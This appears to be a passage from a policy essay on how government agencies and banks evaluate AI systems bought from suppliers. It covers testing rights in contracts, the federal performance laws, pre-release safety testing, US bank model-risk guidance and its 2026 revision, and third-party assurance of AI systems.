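A contract can stop a buyer from testing an AI system. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that was about to license a new AI product when it noticed that the terms prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The school got the clause removed. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, requires federal agencies to ensure that their contracts allow testing. No such rule protected the law school, so it relied on someone noticing the clause.

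### Whether existing law already requires continuing evaluation

Any administration can withdraw the two memoranda. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from the year before, though it kept most of the earlier testing requirements. Ho and colleagues argue that agencies should not need AI-specific instructions, because Congress has long required them to evaluate what they do. They rely on the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, the law on government purchasing, and the Evidence Act, which requires agencies to plan evaluations of their policies.

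The 1993 Act requires an agency to set goals, choose a balanced set of measures, compare the results with the goals and explain any shortfall. An agency that put a chatbot on its pensions helpline could follow the same steps by measuring how often callers got the right answer, how long they waited and what each call cost, then comparing these figures with those from before the chatbot. The supplier's benchmark score would not be part of that comparison, since it is not a result of the pensions service.

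Ho and colleagues also want agencies to use methods that can show whether the AI caused an improvement. Benchmarks, red-teaming, impact assessments and audits have no comparison group, unlike the randomised trials in Penda's clinics.

The researchers argue persuasively that agencies have the authority to do all this, but it is much less certain that agencies have a duty to do it for each AI system. The 1993 Act is about an agency's programmes, so an agency could report faithfully on its pensions service every year without examining the chatbot. Ho and colleagues find that agencies have only partly carried out these laws, and that the laws have so far had little influence on how agencies evaluate AI. Some agencies learned to set targets they knew they could meet. A legal duty to measure performance would not by itself prevent an agency from choosing an easy measure for its chatbot, such as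 the number of conversations.

Agencies may also lack the staff for proper trials. They reported about 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, and classed over a tenth of them as affecting people's rights or safety. Testing those more than 170 systems would take a lot of work. In January 2025 an inspector general found that the Department of Homeland Security had appointed a chief AI officer and set up working groups, but had no plan for carrying out its AI strategy.

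### What government testing before release covers

An agency might hope to rely on the government's own pre-release tests of the most advanced models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs these tests. According to Ho and colleagues, its stated priorities are risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and the abilities of rival countries' models. Britain's AI Security Institute used its hacking challenges to test GPT-6 Astra for a similar purpose.

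These tests check whether a model would give dangerous help to anyone who got hold of it, which no deployer could find out alone. Testers therefore need to find the most the model can do for a skilled and determined user. A benefits office needs to know how the model usually performs when ordinary staff use it with the office's own forms. A model could be no help to a poisoner and still misread one benefit claim in ten. The government's testers also examine the model before any office has written instructions for it or connected it to the office's records, so they could not test the office's product.

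The US government's ARIA programme, run by the standards institute NIST, tested AI applications in a way that comes closer to what deployers need. It covered seven applications from five organisations in three made-up situations, such as planning meals or trips. 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers used the applications, and experts then annotated the conversations. The testers' ratings often disagreed with the annotators'. For one application, field testers rated the risk of invalid results at 5.00 out of 10, while annotators rated it at 3.58. For another, annotators rated the risk higher than red-teamers did, at 3.52 against 2.24. Relying on only the testers or only the annotators would have given a misleading picture of at least one application.

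ARIA published its pilot report in November 2025 and planned sector-specific tests. Ho and colleagues found no public evidence that anyone was carrying out those plans after the Commerce Department reorganised its AI work, though a newer team at CAISI may take over part of the job. Even if ARIA were revived, it would test typical situations, so an agency would learn which kinds of failure to look for but would still have to check its own system for them.

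### Vendor models in American banks

Banks have had guidance on models built by others for longer than most users of AI have. They buy models to score borrowers, detect fraud and value investments, and errors can cost them a lot of money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7.

In its guidance, the OCC (2011) gave the supplier and the bank separate jobs. It told banks to require a supplier to explain the model's design and intended use, provide test results, and disclose the model's assumptions, its limitations and where its use may be problematic. The supplier was also to keep checking the model's performance and tell its clients what it found. Banks were "expected to validate their own use of vendor products". A bank had to find out what data the supplier had used and how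 well they represented its own situation, justify any changes it made to the model, and monitor the results "using the bank's own outcomes".

The last of these involves back-testing, in which the bank compares the model's forecasts with what happened later. Suppose a vendor's model predicts that 3% of a bank's 2,000 new loans, or 60, will default, and 90 do. If defaults are independent, chance alone would produce a result that bad less than once in a thousand times, so the model probably underestimates the risk of this bank's borrowers, though it may still be accurate for the vendor's other clients. But defaults are often not independent, since a factory closure can ruin many borrowers at once, so the bank would have to look into the cause before blaming the model.

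The guidance stated explicitly that developers' tests on data they had set aside do not replace back-testing. It also told banks to record how often staff overrule a model and whether the staff turn out to be right, which is evidence only the bank can collect. If staff are often right, the model probably needs work.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with shorter and softer guidance. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, validating vendor products is still an important part of managing risk, and either the bank or an outside party can do it. Sound practice still includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and monitoring whether it remains accurate and fit for purpose. But the guidance no longer lists what a bank should require from its vendor. It allows for cases where the bank does not receive the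 code, data or method, and its passage on vendors no longer includes the instruction to use the bank's own outcomes.

The new guidance also has less force. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, and that it will mostly be relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or become unsafe. The change is partly realistic for a small bank. With 100 loans and a predicted default rate of 3%, it would see five or more defaults about 18% of the time even if the predicted rate were correct, so it would learn little from back-testing. But a small bank that can't check the model needs the vendor's evidence more than a large bank does, and under the new guidance it is no longer expected to demand any.

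### Generative AI in banks

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents that act on their own. A footnote calls them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that bankers must now settle many of their concerns about AI, especially agents, themselves. A bank thus has detailed principles for a credit score, which regulators and vendors have understood for decades, but no comparable principles for a chatbot that advises its customers. The regulators said in April they planned to ask the industry for information about its use of AI, including these systems.

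In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework intended mainly for generative AI and agents. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, but it covers ordinary customer service and fraud detection. It suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. A basic program with permission to make payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

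The OCC's framework includes sections on vendors and testing, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that it sets no requirements or expectations for banks. The summary describes many steps that a bank "may" take, such as assessing each use before deployment and again after a material change. Validation may also have to adapt to models that a third party supplies and continuously updates. For example, a bank that takes three months to validate a chatbot may finish after the supplier has replaced the model.

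In the meantime, separate guidance from 2023 on dealing with outside firms applies to AI suppliers as it does to any others, and it keeps banks responsible for work they hand over. Regulators proposed a replacement in September 2026. Comments are open until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026), so the new version is not yet in force.

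### How much of the burden suppliers should carry

The best argument for asking more of suppliers is that they have the information, so requiring users to investigate achieves little unless suppliers are required to answer. Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reports that American regulators want more oversight of the companies that run banks' basic account systems, because these companies sometimes tell banks little and can disrupt banks' efforts to check them. If a bank struggles to get answers from a firm its whole business depends on, a clinic is unlikely to do better with a large AI developer.

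Suppliers also have the expertise, and users would otherwise repeat one another's work. If 300 banks each spend 100 hours finding out how the same model handles missing data, they spend 30,000 hours on a question that has one answer. The ABA Banking Journal reports that the American Bankers Association has asked regulators to support common standards for checking suppliers and to examine more suppliers directly. The banks are right about questions like this, though they also have an obvious interest in passing on the work.

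Other questions have a different answer at each of the 300 banks. How often the model is wrong about a bank's borrowers depends on who they are, and whether staff notice the errors depends on how the bank has trained its staff. To measure these things, the supplier would have to run a study inside every bank, using that bank's records. The bank also chooses the threshold, the task and how much to trust the output. It would have little reason to make those choices carefully if it could meet its responsibility by filing the supplier's report. One merit of the "non-delegable" duty in Bridges is that it does not allow this.

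Relying on one supplier's test is also risky when many firms use the same model. If the test missed a fault, every bank that accepted the test would have that fault, and they might all misjudge the same borrowers in the same month. If three hundred banks ran their own checks, each check would be weaker, but some would probably find the fault.

Users who can't produce their share of the evidence could hire an outside assessor. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) notes that many organisations lack the capacity to design their own checks, and proposes a standard procedure for assessors to follow. It begins with a table that assigns each stage of a system's life to particular people, from the developer to the staff who use it. The assessors then interview these people, examine the data and results, and rate the work against a list of good practice.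 The researchers have tried the procedure on two systems, a company's document-labelling tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and asked six experts for their views. The results are early evidence that the procedure finds problems, but they do not yet show that it makes systems work better.

An assessor who visits the user can examine what a supplier's auditor never sees, such as what housing officers do when they disagree with the tool. The assessor still needs the supplier's test results and permission to run new tests. Of the rules compared here, only the American federal ones expressly use the contract to protect the buyer's freedom to test, and they cover only federal agencies. A hospital, employer or bank has to ask for that permission before it signs, when it can still choose another supplier.
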